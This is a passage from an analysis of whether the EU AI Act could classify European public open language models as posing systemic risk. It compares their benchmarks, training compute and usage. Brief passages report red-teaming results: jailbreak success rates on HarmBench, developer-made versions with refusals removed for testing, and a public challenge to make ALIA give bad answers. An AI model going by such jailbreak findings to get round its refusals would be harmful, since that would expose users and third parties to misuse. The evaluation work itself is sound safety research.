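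The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they share staff or resources with the provider or have had contracts with it in the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to find experts to evaluate OpenEuroLLM's models, because the consortium's 20 members include many of the European groups that build such models.

### After the decision

A designated provider has no transition period under Article 52. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

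The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission based its decision on capabilities, the release of much stronger models by other developers should count as a new reason, because the standard is relative to other models. If it relied on reach, a large fall in the number of users should count. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to do a full reassessment. If it does one and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

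A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to ask the EU's General Court to annul it, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The provider's duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them. A provider that waits six months for a reassessment will have missed the deadline for challenging the original decision. It could probably still challenge a refusal to lift the designation, but that case would mainly be about what had changed.

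### Is wide use enough?

The argument that wide reach alone is not enough for designation starts from Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The definition mentions reach only as one way in which such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. The other is actual or foreseeable harm, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. On this reading, wide use can increase a risk that comes from advanced capabilities, but it cannot create a systemic risk without them.

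Article 52(4) supports this reading because the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", which requires it to find a risk that meets the definition. The rebuttal procedure also supports it. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can avoid the status by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so it would be odd if a weaker model could get the status just for being popular.

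Carey, too, describes Annex XIII as a way of determining high-impact capabilities, with user numbers among the indicators. This reading formally keeps the capability requirement but stretches it, because popularity is poor evidence of what a model can do. A cheap, fast model may have more users than a much more capable one.

The opposite argument relies on Article 51(1)(b), which refers to "capabilities or an impact". If designation always required advanced capabilities, the words "or an impact" would add nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. The criterion on reach would also have little purpose. Under recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page says that systemic risks increase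 with both capabilities and reach.

The Commission's own statements tend to support this reading. In its early Q&A, the Commission says that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risk through their reach. Under the guidelines, it can also designate a model after accepting the provider's arguments against the presumption. If those arguments showed that the model lacked high-impact capabilities, and the model has not changed since, the Commission would have to base the designation on the model's impact.

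Recital 111 is weaker support than it seems for the view that impact can be enough, because the same sentence begins by attributing systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", and a recital cannot widen a definition in the Act's articles. But that view does not depend on the recital, since Article 51 itself contains the words "or an impact".

The better reading of Article 51(1)(b) is that a model need not match the most advanced ones to be designated, because the provision makes impact an alternative to capabilities. A high user count alone is probably not enough, because the Commission still has to identify a systemic risk.

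The two provisions are consistent if Article 3(65) describes the type of risk that comes with advanced general-purpose models, though only the Court of Justice can settle whether this reading is correct. The Commission could then designate a somewhat weaker model if so many people and firms depended on it that it created this type of risk on an equivalent scale. For example, if thousands of firms used the model to write software, it could introduce the same security flaw into all their products, but it would be much less likely to cause harm on that scale if they used it only to sort their email.

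### Reasons and proportionality

EU institutions have to give reasons for their decisions, in enough detail for the people affected to decide whether to sue and for a court to review the decision. Since Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria, the Commission would have to explain which criteria were decisive and why they outweighed the others, including training compute below the threshold. Under the principle of equal treatment, it would also need a good reason to designate one model but not a similar one.

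EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, but they check whether its facts are accurate, whether it has considered all the relevant evidence and whether that evidence supports its conclusion. A decision based on a single benchmark, or on download figures presented as user numbers, would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

The provider should also get a chance to respond before the decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives this right, and access to the Commission's file, to anyone facing an individual decision that would harm their interests, although the guidelines mention these rights only for providers whose arguments against the presumption fail. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, also gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. These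 include at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases. The 2026 implementing regulation sets a longer minimum of 21 days, but only for proceedings that could end in a fine.

Proportionality would require the Commission to show that the extra duties can reduce the risk, that a milder measure would not work as well, and that the burden is not excessive compared with the benefit. It has to consider this mainly when deciding whether to designate, because a designated provider has all the extra duties. Carey criticises this all-or-nothing classification as a departure from the Act's graduated approach to AI systems. The provider can adapt its measures to the risk, but it cannot leave out a whole duty.

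To designate an open model, the Commission would have to explain what the developers could still do about copies on other people's computers. The developers could evaluate the model, report incidents and publish a safer version, but withdrawing the original would not delete existing copies. If the danger came from one product built on the model, the rules for AI systems might deal with it with less burden on the developers.

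### An invented example

Take an imaginary dense model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. Its training compute is:

6 × 40 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 29% of the threshold. The developers have released the model openly and run a hosted service, which has 12,000 registered business users in the EU and 300,000 registered end-users. The model scores well below the leading models on general benchmarks.

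The model's parameters, data, compute and benchmark results all weigh against designation. Its 12,000 business users weigh in favour, because with more than 10,000 the Commission could presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market. The Commission would still have to identify a systemic risk. To do so, it would need to know what the firms use the model for, how many depend on it for something important, how easily they could switch to another model, and what would happen if the model failed in the same way for all of them. It would then have to compare this impact with that of the most advanced models. If most of the firms had only registered to try the service, the case for designation would fail.

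Suppose instead that the model has only 500 business users, but its developers trained it partly on answers from a much stronger model. With ordinary tools, it finds security holes in software as well as the leading models do. The Commission could then designate it based on its capabilities, and the low compute figure would matter little, because compute is only a proxy for what the tests measure directly. The Commission would need to run the same tests on this model and the leading ones, with the same tools and a similar number of attempts. It would also have to check that the model had not seen the test problems during training, and should ideally have independent experts repeat the work.

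The provider's best defence would be that its model matches the leading models in only one field. Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities, does not specify whether a model must match them in every field. The annex's reference to biological sequences suggests that one dangerous ability could be enough, and an attacker may need only one. But the annex also counts the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, which is a measure of breadth. The Commission would have to address the provider's argument in the reasons for its decision.

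## How do the public models' capabilities compare with the most advanced models?

The public models score far below the most advanced ones on published benchmarks. The strongest public model, Apertus 1.5 70B, gets 56% on a standard test of expert knowledge, while Google's openly available Gemma 4 31B, with less than half as many parameters, gets 85%. The leading companies' closed models are stronger still. Low training compute explains only part of this gap, because other developers have built much better models with training compute below the threshold.

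### Scores on the same tests

The broadest comparison is in EPFL's technical report on Apertus 1.5, published in October 2026. The Apertus team itself tested all the models in the table, with their optional thinking modes switched off. MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, each with up to ten possible answers, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. Scores are percentages.

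| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 44.7 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 46.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 49.1 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 56.4 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66.0 | 35.3 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1 | 58.5 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.9 | 61.8 | 89.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.8 | 72.1 | 96.4 | 92.0 |

The last four models are included for comparison, though none is among the most advanced. OLMo comes from the American non-profit Ai2, which publishes its training data, as the public projects do. Meta, Alibaba and Google publish the parameters of the other three. A model that scores 28 points below Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro must trail the leading closed models by at least about as much.

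The public models' weakness is clearest on GPQA, where EuroLLM-22B and Apertus score not much above the 25% expected from random guessing. The best models in the table get close to full marks in mathematics and programming, so these tests can no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. Harder tests would probably show a wider gap between the public models and the leading ones.

The EuroLLM team's own comparison gives similar results where it overlaps with the Apertus team's. *EuroLLM-22B* reports 50.8% on MMLU-Pro for the team's own model and 41.9% for Apertus 1.0 70B. Each team scored its own model higher than the other team did, but by less than three points. The differences are larger in mathematics, where the EuroLLM team measured 54.5% for its model and the Apertus team measured 43.2% for the same model. One likely reason is that the EuroLLM team had other language models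 judge the answers, which is more forgiving of bad formatting.

The gap remains even with thinking mode. Thinking mode raises Apertus 1.5 70B's score from 64.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, but only to 21.7% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The thinking version of OLMo 3.1 32B scores 78.8% on the same AIME problems.

**ALIA-40b.** Neither team included ALIA-40b. The *AMALIA* project, which builds a model for European Portuguese, tested the Barcelona centre's much smaller Salamandra-7B, partly on machine-translated questions. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) gives Salamandra's scores as 47.1% on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 18.7% on school-level word problems in mathematics. These scores are weak evidence about ALIA-40b, which has almost six times as many parameters. Its training compute is a better guide, and lies between those of EuroLLM-22B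 and Apertus. Its developers also fine-tuned it on fewer examples than were used for either of those models. To come near Gemma 4 31B, ALIA-40b would have to be remarkably good for a model with its training compute.

**Prelude 9B.** Prelude is a base model, which continues a text but has not learned to follow instructions, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Cornelißen describes it as broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of its size. In the Apertus team's tests, the base versions of three such models, Apertus 1.5 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Marin 8B, score between 31% and 39% on MMLU-Pro. Instruction tuning should help, but the instruction-tuned Apertus 1.5 8B reaches only 48.8%.

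### Where the public models do well

The public models are much more competitive in translation. The Apertus team tested models on translating Swiss government texts between English, German, French and Italian, and EuroLLM-22B scored within 0.3 points of Gemma 4 31B on an automatic quality measure in all twelve directions. Apertus 1.5 8B is much better than Gemma at translating German into varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, because its developers trained it specifically for this.

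The Apertus team also tested models on 911 exceptionally hard translations, and Apertus 1.5 8B outperformed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model from Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the 8B model's score of 1.32% amounts to 12 correct translations. The 70B model translated six correctly.

Strength in translation would probably not justify a designation. The Act leaves open whether a model must match the leaders in every field, but strength in one field would count only if advanced capabilities in that field create a systemic risk. Proficiency in Romansh seems unlikely to create one. The public projects also hope to do well on general knowledge in many languages, but Apertus 1.5 70B scores 66.5% on this, compared with 84.7% for Gemma.

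Autonomy is more relevant to risk, but there is less evidence about it. Apertus 1.5 70B scores 70.1% on single-step tool calls, close to Llama 3.3 70B's 71.6%. But autonomy requires many steps, and two limitations make that harder for the model. It cannot use tools and thinking mode together, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's model card. It also handles long texts poorly. On a test of finding and combining information in about 256,000 tokens, it scores 45.6%, compared with 94.8% for Qwen3.5-27B.

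### A proposed test for high-impact capabilities

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. The European Commission could use this method, which three outside experts developed for its research service, the Joint Research Centre. The Centre released the study in October 2025 as one of six on general-purpose models, none of which represents the Commission's position (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

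Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so the method summarises their results in a single score. The experts tested 33 models on four benchmarks, put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. This score accounts for 69% of the variation in the results. To calculate it, one takes each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a weight, which is 3.27 for GPQA-Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. The score is the sum of the four products minus 5.25.

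GPQA-Diamond is a particularly demanding part of GPQA, and MATH level 5 is the hardest category of a larger mathematics set. After adjusting for their different spreads, the benchmarks have almost equal influence on the score. In the experts' example, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, which scores 0.99. A model would therefore need a score of at least 0.99 to count as having high-impact capabilities.

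To save effort, the experts propose testing in stages. The first stage rules out models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second uses GPQA-Diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. All three percentages are illustrative. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests, which should include longer software and machine-learning tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

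EuroLLM-22B and both versions of Apertus fail at the first stage. Apertus 1.5 70B fails even in thinking mode, which raises its MMLU-Pro score only to 57.7%.

The combined score measures how far the public models are from the most advanced ones. The published results do not include MATH level 5, so the calculations below use MATH-500 instead. This overstates the public models' capabilities, because MATH-500 also contains easier problems. The Apertus team does not specify whether its GPQA results are for the Diamond subset.

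| Model | Who ran the tests | MMLU-Pro | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | EPFL | 84.8% | 3.4 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Hobbhahn and colleagues | 79.2% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hobbhahn and colleagues | 76.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | Hobbhahn and colleagues | 73.5% | 1.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | EPFL | 56.4% | 0.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | *EuroLLM-22B* | 50.8% | −0.7 |
| EuroLLM-22B | EPFL | 49.1% | −0.9 |
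| Apertus 1.0 70B | EPFL | 44.7% | −1.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | *EuroLLM-22B* | 41.9% | −1.6 |

Apertus 1.5 70B scores about the same as the small commercial models of late 2024, such as Amazon's Nova Lite. This result depends somewhat on which published figures one uses. Another table in the Apertus report lists the model's HumanEval score as 88.6% instead of 70.3%, and a third lists its GPQA score with thinking on as 37.3%. Using the best published figure for every benchmark raises its overall score to 0.93, just short of GPT-4o, but the model would still fail the first stage.

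GPT-4o is also too weak a reference for 2026. The experts wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025, and they recommend updating the benchmarks and cut-offs every six months. Llama 3.3 70B is not one of the most advanced models, but with a score of about 1.9 it would count as one if the Commission kept GPT-4o as the reference.

Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, Apertus 70B gained almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro. Another nine points in the next version would take it past the 65% cut-off. If the Commission relies on an outdated test, it could therefore mistake a public model that is catching up with 2024 models for one that has reached the frontier.

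The study is a proof of concept, and Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge errors in their data. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranks third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That figure cannot be right and may be a statistical estimate of a missing value. But the overall ranking is fairly stable when they add random noise or leave out a benchmark.

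A more basic limitation is that the method measures only general ability. A model could be mediocre overall and still match the leaders in one dangerous field, such as finding security holes. The experts note that programming benchmarks would reveal little about a model's abilities in biology. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks broad high-impact capabilities, but it does not replace tests for specific dangers.

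### Strong models below the threshold

The best objection to relying on compute is that some models have come near the frontier with far less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, is the best-known case. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion training tokens:

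6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the systemic-risk threshold and less than half that of Apertus 1.5 70B. Yet it ranks fifth of the 33 models in the study for the Joint Research Centre, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and three OpenAI reasoning models score higher.

In the same table, Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, well below GPT-4o, even though Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at more than three times the threshold. In early 2025, a regulator who looked only at compute would have classified Llama as having systemic risk and missed the stronger DeepSeek model.

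Small models released in 2026 show how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Gemma 4 31B would need about 54 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and Qwen3.5-27B about 62 trillion, so the main training of both probably stayed below it. With thinking off, Gemma scores about as well as o1-preview, the second-best model in the study's table, but the test conditions differed, so the match is approximate. The leading models have also improved since then, so this result does not put Gemma at the 2026 frontier. But if a small model can match the leaders of early 2025, a larger one below the threshold could plausibly come closer to the leading models of its own time.

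Apertus 1.0 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and were trained on roughly the same number of tokens, so their main training runs used almost equal compute. But Llama scores 26 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 38 points higher on HumanEval. EuroLLM-22B also beats Apertus 1.0 70B on all four tests in the first table, although it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

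### How developers get more from the same compute

Better training text is one way to improve a model's capabilities. The EuroLLM team used a classifier to rate web pages for educational value from 0 to 5 and saved the best ones for the later phases of training. Public projects also accept limits on their data that companies may not. The Apertus developers use only openly available text, exclude material with restrictive licences and remove pages whose owners have since opted out of AI training. These limits probably reduce performance somewhat, although the developers could still improve how they select from the remaining text.

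Distillation saves compute because the smaller model learns from finished solutions, often with all the reasoning steps, and does not have to discover the methods itself.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It can turn a model that occasionally finds the right solution into one that usually does.

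A mixture-of-experts design like DeepSeek-V3's helps too, but the largest models of all five public projects are dense.

Distillation and reinforcement learning help explain why Apertus 1.5 improved so much with only 13% more pre-training compute. Its fine-tuning data include reasoning written by larger models. Reinforcement learning then raised the 70B model's score on a planning benchmark by 11 points. The next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers, raised its MMLU-Pro score from 44.4% to 56.9%.

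These techniques do not always improve performance. The Apertus team found that training the 8B model on written-out reasoning raised its mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points with thinking turned on, but lowered its scores on two instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points. Those scores fell mainly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning got stuck in repetition and never reached an answer.

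The team's reinforcement-learning experiments were also small. Each run had 200 steps with 512 answers of at most 14,336 tokens, or up to 1.5 billion tokens in total. At eight FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the 8B model's main training took. The final models' reinforcement learning may have used more compute, but the team could clearly do much more of it without approaching the threshold.

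EuroLLM-22B uses only a limited form of distillation, fine-tuning on answers that other open models generated. Its team deliberately removed all written-out reasoning from the data and describes only fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. That may be sensible for a translation and general-purpose assistant, but it leaves out the techniques behind the largest recent gains in mathematics.

A public project could therefore make its model much more capable without crossing the threshold. It would need a strong teacher model whose licence allows such training, good problems with checkable answers and the staff to run large-scale reinforcement learning. Outsiders could do the same with a downloaded copy. OLMo 3.1 32B, which uses fully open data, is well ahead of every public European model in the first table, and it would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

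### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The Apertus developers have tested their models for dangerous capabilities but published only part of the results. The main published result comes from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Apertus 1.5 70B scores 56.7%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B at 57.1%.

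Results for base models are more informative, because a model trained to refuse such questions may score below its actual ability. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scores 63.7% as a base model but 45.8% after further training. Among the base models, EuroLLM-22B scores 52.5%, Apertus 1.5 70B 55.9% and Qwen3.5-27B 70.0%. Anyone looking for this kind of knowledge could therefore get more of it from a freely available non-European model. The test is limited, because answering questions about a weapon is much easier than building one.

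The Apertus team also had people review each candidate model before release, and these reviewers could block it. They checked for risks including weapons, offensive hacking and disinformation. Since anyone can train an open model to stop refusing, the team also tested versions it had made with the refusals removed, and gave outside evaluators access to them. This is the right approach for an open model, because it measures what the model can do regardless of its refusal training.

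The team keeps its detailed criteria secret, saying they could help attackers. It provides the review report on request, so the Commission could ask for a copy. Until the report is public, outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

Refusals offer little protection. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes attempts to trick the model, 29% of the attempts succeeded against Apertus 1.5 70B. EPFL's report describes limited capability, rather than good behaviour, as the main defence against malicious use. That defence will weaken as the models improve, so each new version needs testing, even if its training compute barely changes.

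The other projects' published evaluations are less useful for this purpose. The suite in *EuroLLM-22B* covers general knowledge, science, programming, instruction following and translation. Cornelißen reports language and knowledge benchmarks for Prelude and warns that it has no safety filtering and never refuses requests. For a base model of that size, the lack of refusals matters less than its knowledge, which is probably not much greater than that of other small open models.

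## Could a public model be designated because of how widely it is used?

None of the public models is known to have close to 10,000 business users in the EU, the figure at which Annex XIII presumes a high market impact. Apertus has passed four million downloads, but its team knows of only about 70 outside deployments. The true number of users could be much higher, because anyone can download these models and nobody keeps a register of the people and firms that use them.

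### What the 10,000 figure counts

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces criterion (f), under which the presumption applies once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU. This is a low bar, because the EU has more than 30 million businesses and about one in 3,000 would be enough. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, also has a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts only businesses that were active during the year and requires 45 million monthly end-users as well. The AI Act counts all registered businesses equally, however much they use the model, including those that signed up for a free trial and never returned.

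The annex does not define a business user, so it is unclear whether a ministry or a university is one, or whether ten employees of the same firm with separate accounts count as one user or ten. It also does not specify whether to combine the users of different versions of a model. The Commission treats later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it would probably add the users of Apertus 1.0 70B to those of version 1.5, but the 8-billion-parameter model would need its own count.

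Criterion (g) also counts only registered end-users, so people who used a chat page without an account would not add to the total.

### Open models have users but no register

The developer of a closed model usually runs the service people use it through and can count the accounts. With an open model, a firm can copy the parameters to its own servers and never contact the developers again. Martin Jaggi of the Apertus project told ti8m, the website of a Swiss IT company, that the team cannot fully track the model's use for this reason.

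Apertus 1.5 is a partial exception. According to Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons built around the model, users must log in to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and accept conditions before they can download it. These accounts could arguably count as registered users. But an account name may not show whether its owner is a business or where the owner is based, and a whole ministry can use a copy downloaded through one account.

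Many people use open models through a service that someone else runs. Public AI, the official international host of Apertus, set aside over 115,000 GPU-hours for it at launch, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). NVIDIA offers EuroLLM-9B under its own trial terms, and its *EuroLLM-9B-Instruct* page states that the company neither owns nor developed the model. People who sign up for these services are customers of Public AI or NVIDIA.

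Accounts with companies that host the model could still count towards the 10,000, because criterion (f) does not specify who has to make the model available. But they would be hard to count. The developers do not have the hosts' customer lists, and the Commission's power to request information under Article 91 covers the model's provider, not every company that hosts it.

### Why wide use might be a risk in itself

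In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that a widely used model can pose systemic risks even if it is far from the frontier. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, in the same series as Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for measuring capabilities.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model, but not people who only read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision. If such indirect exposure counted, every internet user could count toward the major models' reach, and the measure would be useless for regulation.

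They argue that bias in a chatbot influences what information its users see and how it is framed. The effect on one person may be tiny, but across millions it could shift public opinion or reinforce prejudices. Their examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that falls back on gender stereotypes in creative writing, and one that spreads American cultural norms. Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases, and they do harm even when no one misuses the model.

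Röttger and colleagues concede that the risks from a model's reach are probably less severe than those from advanced capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harm from reach is almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

This is plausible, but the study supports it with examples and doesn't measure how much any model has changed what people believe. The argument also depends on a model being widely used, and the public models are not. A little-used European model might reduce one of the risks by giving people an alternative to models with an American outlook. The Commission would also need evidence that the particular model is biased. BSC-LT describes a comprehensive evaluation of ALIA-40b's social and cognitive biases as ongoing work.

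### How the study would measure reach

Röttger and colleagues propose counting users separately for each way of accessing a model:

| Access | What the operator counts each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page with accounts | Registered users who send more than N requests to the model | Someone has to choose N |
| Chat page without accounts | Internet (IP) addresses that send more than N requests | One person can have several addresses |
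| API, through which other programs use the model | Account holders who make more than N requests | One account may serve a very large number of people |

N should be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. This method ignores unused accounts, which the annex counts.

To address the weakness of API counts, the study proposes that app operators report their users too. Suppose 50,000 pupils use a homework app that a company built on Apertus through a single API account at Public AI. Public AI would report one user and the company would report 50,000. The total of 50,001 wrongly includes the company as a user, but the error is negligible.

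Under the study's proposal, whoever makes a model available to users would have to report, which for Apertus would mean hosts such as Public AI and any service the developers run themselves. Each would send the regulator a monthly file, and the regulator would add up the users of each model. Operators with few users would be exempt. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of operators reporting. A second threshold, which they suggest might be in the millions, would determine when a model's reach becomes relevant to systemic risk. They would collect reports for several months before fixing either number, because there is very little public information on how many people use each model.

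A figure in the millions refers to people, while the annex's 10,000 refers to businesses, so the two are closer than they look. Ten thousand businesses could mean a million users if each had 100 employees using the model, or only 10,000 if they were all sole traders.

The method suits open models less well than closed ones. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large operators to serve most users, but an open model could spread through many small installations. If 2,000 firms each ran a copy for 500 employees, the model would have a million users, but none of the firms would have to report under a threshold of 1,000 users. The regulator could lower the threshold, but many more firms would then have to report. The study also leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

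### Would the extra duties reduce these risks?

Designation would achieve little if the duties under Article 55 did nothing about bias. Röttger and colleagues checked whether they did in the third draft of the Code of Practice, then the latest version. All four risks it singled out came from advanced capabilities, and its drafters had deliberately narrowed the list. The draft included discrimination and risks to democracy only among the other risks a provider might consider.

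The study nevertheless concludes that most of the commitments are general enough to cover risks that come from a model's reach. A provider that has to assess and document risks can test for political bias as well as for knowledge of weapons. But protecting the model's parameters against theft does nothing about bias, and is pointless for a model that anyone can download. Incident reporting is also poorly suited to such risks, because a gradual shift in opinion produces no single incident to report.

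Röttger and colleagues do not recommend for or against using reach in this way. They warn that it could burden more providers, draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities and require the regulator to develop a second kind of expertise. Some governments might also see rules on bias as political.

### How widely the public models are used

Apertus has the best-documented use. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 external deployments and more than 100 derivative versions, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Even if each of those 70 deployments belonged to a different EU business, the number of businesses would have to grow about 140-fold to reach 10,000.

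Most of the publicly named users are outside the EU. They include the canton of Ticino, pilot projects at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and the city of Zurich, and a research programme in Singapore that adapted the model to Southeast Asian languages. Jaggi also mentioned the University of Göttingen in Germany, which is in the EU but may not be a business user. Commercial interest is mixed. The Ticino company Artificialy told Swissinfo that it works extensively with Apertus, while the Zurich agency Liip had not yet used it in any client project.

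*Más de 1.000 personas colaboran en el desafío* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) states that companies and public administrations already use ALIA, but gives no user numbers. In January 2025, the Spanish government announced two pilots, an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a medical application (esmartcity.es, 2025). By December 2025, six demonstration centres had developed uses in fields such as law, emergency management and checking news stories, according to the same ministry (2025).

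The ministry gives one head count. In early 2026, 974 volunteers took part online in a public challenge to make ALIA-40b give bad answers, and made 29,404 attempts. These figures don't show how widely the model is used outside the test.

Prelude 9B is too new for its adoption figures to be very informative. GPT-SW3 is the least relevant model because it may not count as a general-purpose model.

### What a download count can show

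Hugging Face displays each model's downloads over the past month. The figures below come from Swiss AI Initiative's pages *Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509* and *Apertus-70B-2509*, utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B-Instruct* and its page for the base model, and BSC-LT's page for ALIA. They are from different months.

| Model | Downloads in a month | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B, chat version | 116,417 | June 2026 |
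| EuroLLM-22B, chat version | 46,259 | January 2026 |
| EuroLLM-22B, base version | 2,517 | September 2026 |
| ALIA-40b, 2026 chat version | 1,059 | September 2026 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B, base version | 528 | July 2026 |

These figures measure downloads, not users. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts requests for certain files on its own servers and receives no information from the user's side. Its *Hub documentation* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user. A company whose servers download the model again at every restart could add hundreds of downloads a month by itself. One download can also serve thousands of people, and copies that firms pass on internally are not counted.

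Röttger and colleagues therefore reject downloads, likes, press coverage and search volume as measures of reach. None of these shows how many people use a model in a given month, or how many of those users are in the EU. They also reject surveys, partly because people often do not know which model they are using.

The number of downloads doesn't rule out wide use either. If one in 400 of Apertus's four million downloads had each gone to a different EU business, 10,000 businesses would have a copy. The low number of known deployments makes this unlikely, but Lavrovsky can only know about deployments that are public or that someone has told him about.

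The small Apertus chat model has far more downloads than the large base model, which suggests that people prefer the smaller one, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because chat versions generally attract more downloads. Small models cost less to run and can be good enough for a narrow task. Ticino chose the 8B model for translation, and after fine-tuning it scored 94% in Artificialy's tests, compared with 92% for the unmodified 70B model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The most widely used public model may therefore be one whose training compute is less than a tenth of the threshold.

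### A government that adopts one model

A public model could become important with few business users if a government used it throughout its services. This could realistically happen with ALIA, which the Spanish government commissioned partly for that purpose. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, already lists ALIA among the open models that an organisation can run on its own infrastructure.

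The annex's criteria would cover very little of this use. For example, an EU government might install a public model in 15 ministries for 200,000 officials and offer citizens an assistant that five million people log in to use. The ministries would count as at most 15 business users, and perhaps none, so the presumption in criterion (f) would not apply. Under criterion (g), the model would have 5.2 million registered end-users if the officials also had accounts. If the citizens' assistant didn't require a login, that figure would fall to 200,000, although just as many people would be using the model.

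The study's method would cover both groups of direct users. It would miss people whose benefit claims an official assessed with the model's help, because they never interact with it. Röttger and colleagues also exclude the risks of using a model in critical settings such as healthcare or infrastructure, where the danger depends on what the model does rather than how many people use it. For a government model, those risks may be the more serious ones, because a recurring error could affect every office that relies on it.

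The Commission would still have to explain why one country's dependence on a model amounted to a systemic risk for the EU. That would be easier if several governments had adopted the same model. The Commission would also have to consider how easily governments could replace it. Ticino's experience suggests that switching can be easy, at least for translation, because the canton's software used a model from the French company Mistral before Artificialy switched it to Apertus. A government that had built hundreds of procedures around one model would find switching harder.

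The government would control much of the risk, since it decides what the model may do and whether an official checks the answers. BSC-LT advises against using ALIA-40b in critical applications without extensive testing, and its disclaimer makes those who deploy the model responsible for the risks. The disclaimer would not release the Barcelona centre from its own duties if the Commission designated the model. But the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits, and these rules apply to the specific use that causes the concern.

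### Why designation is simpler under the Digital Services Act

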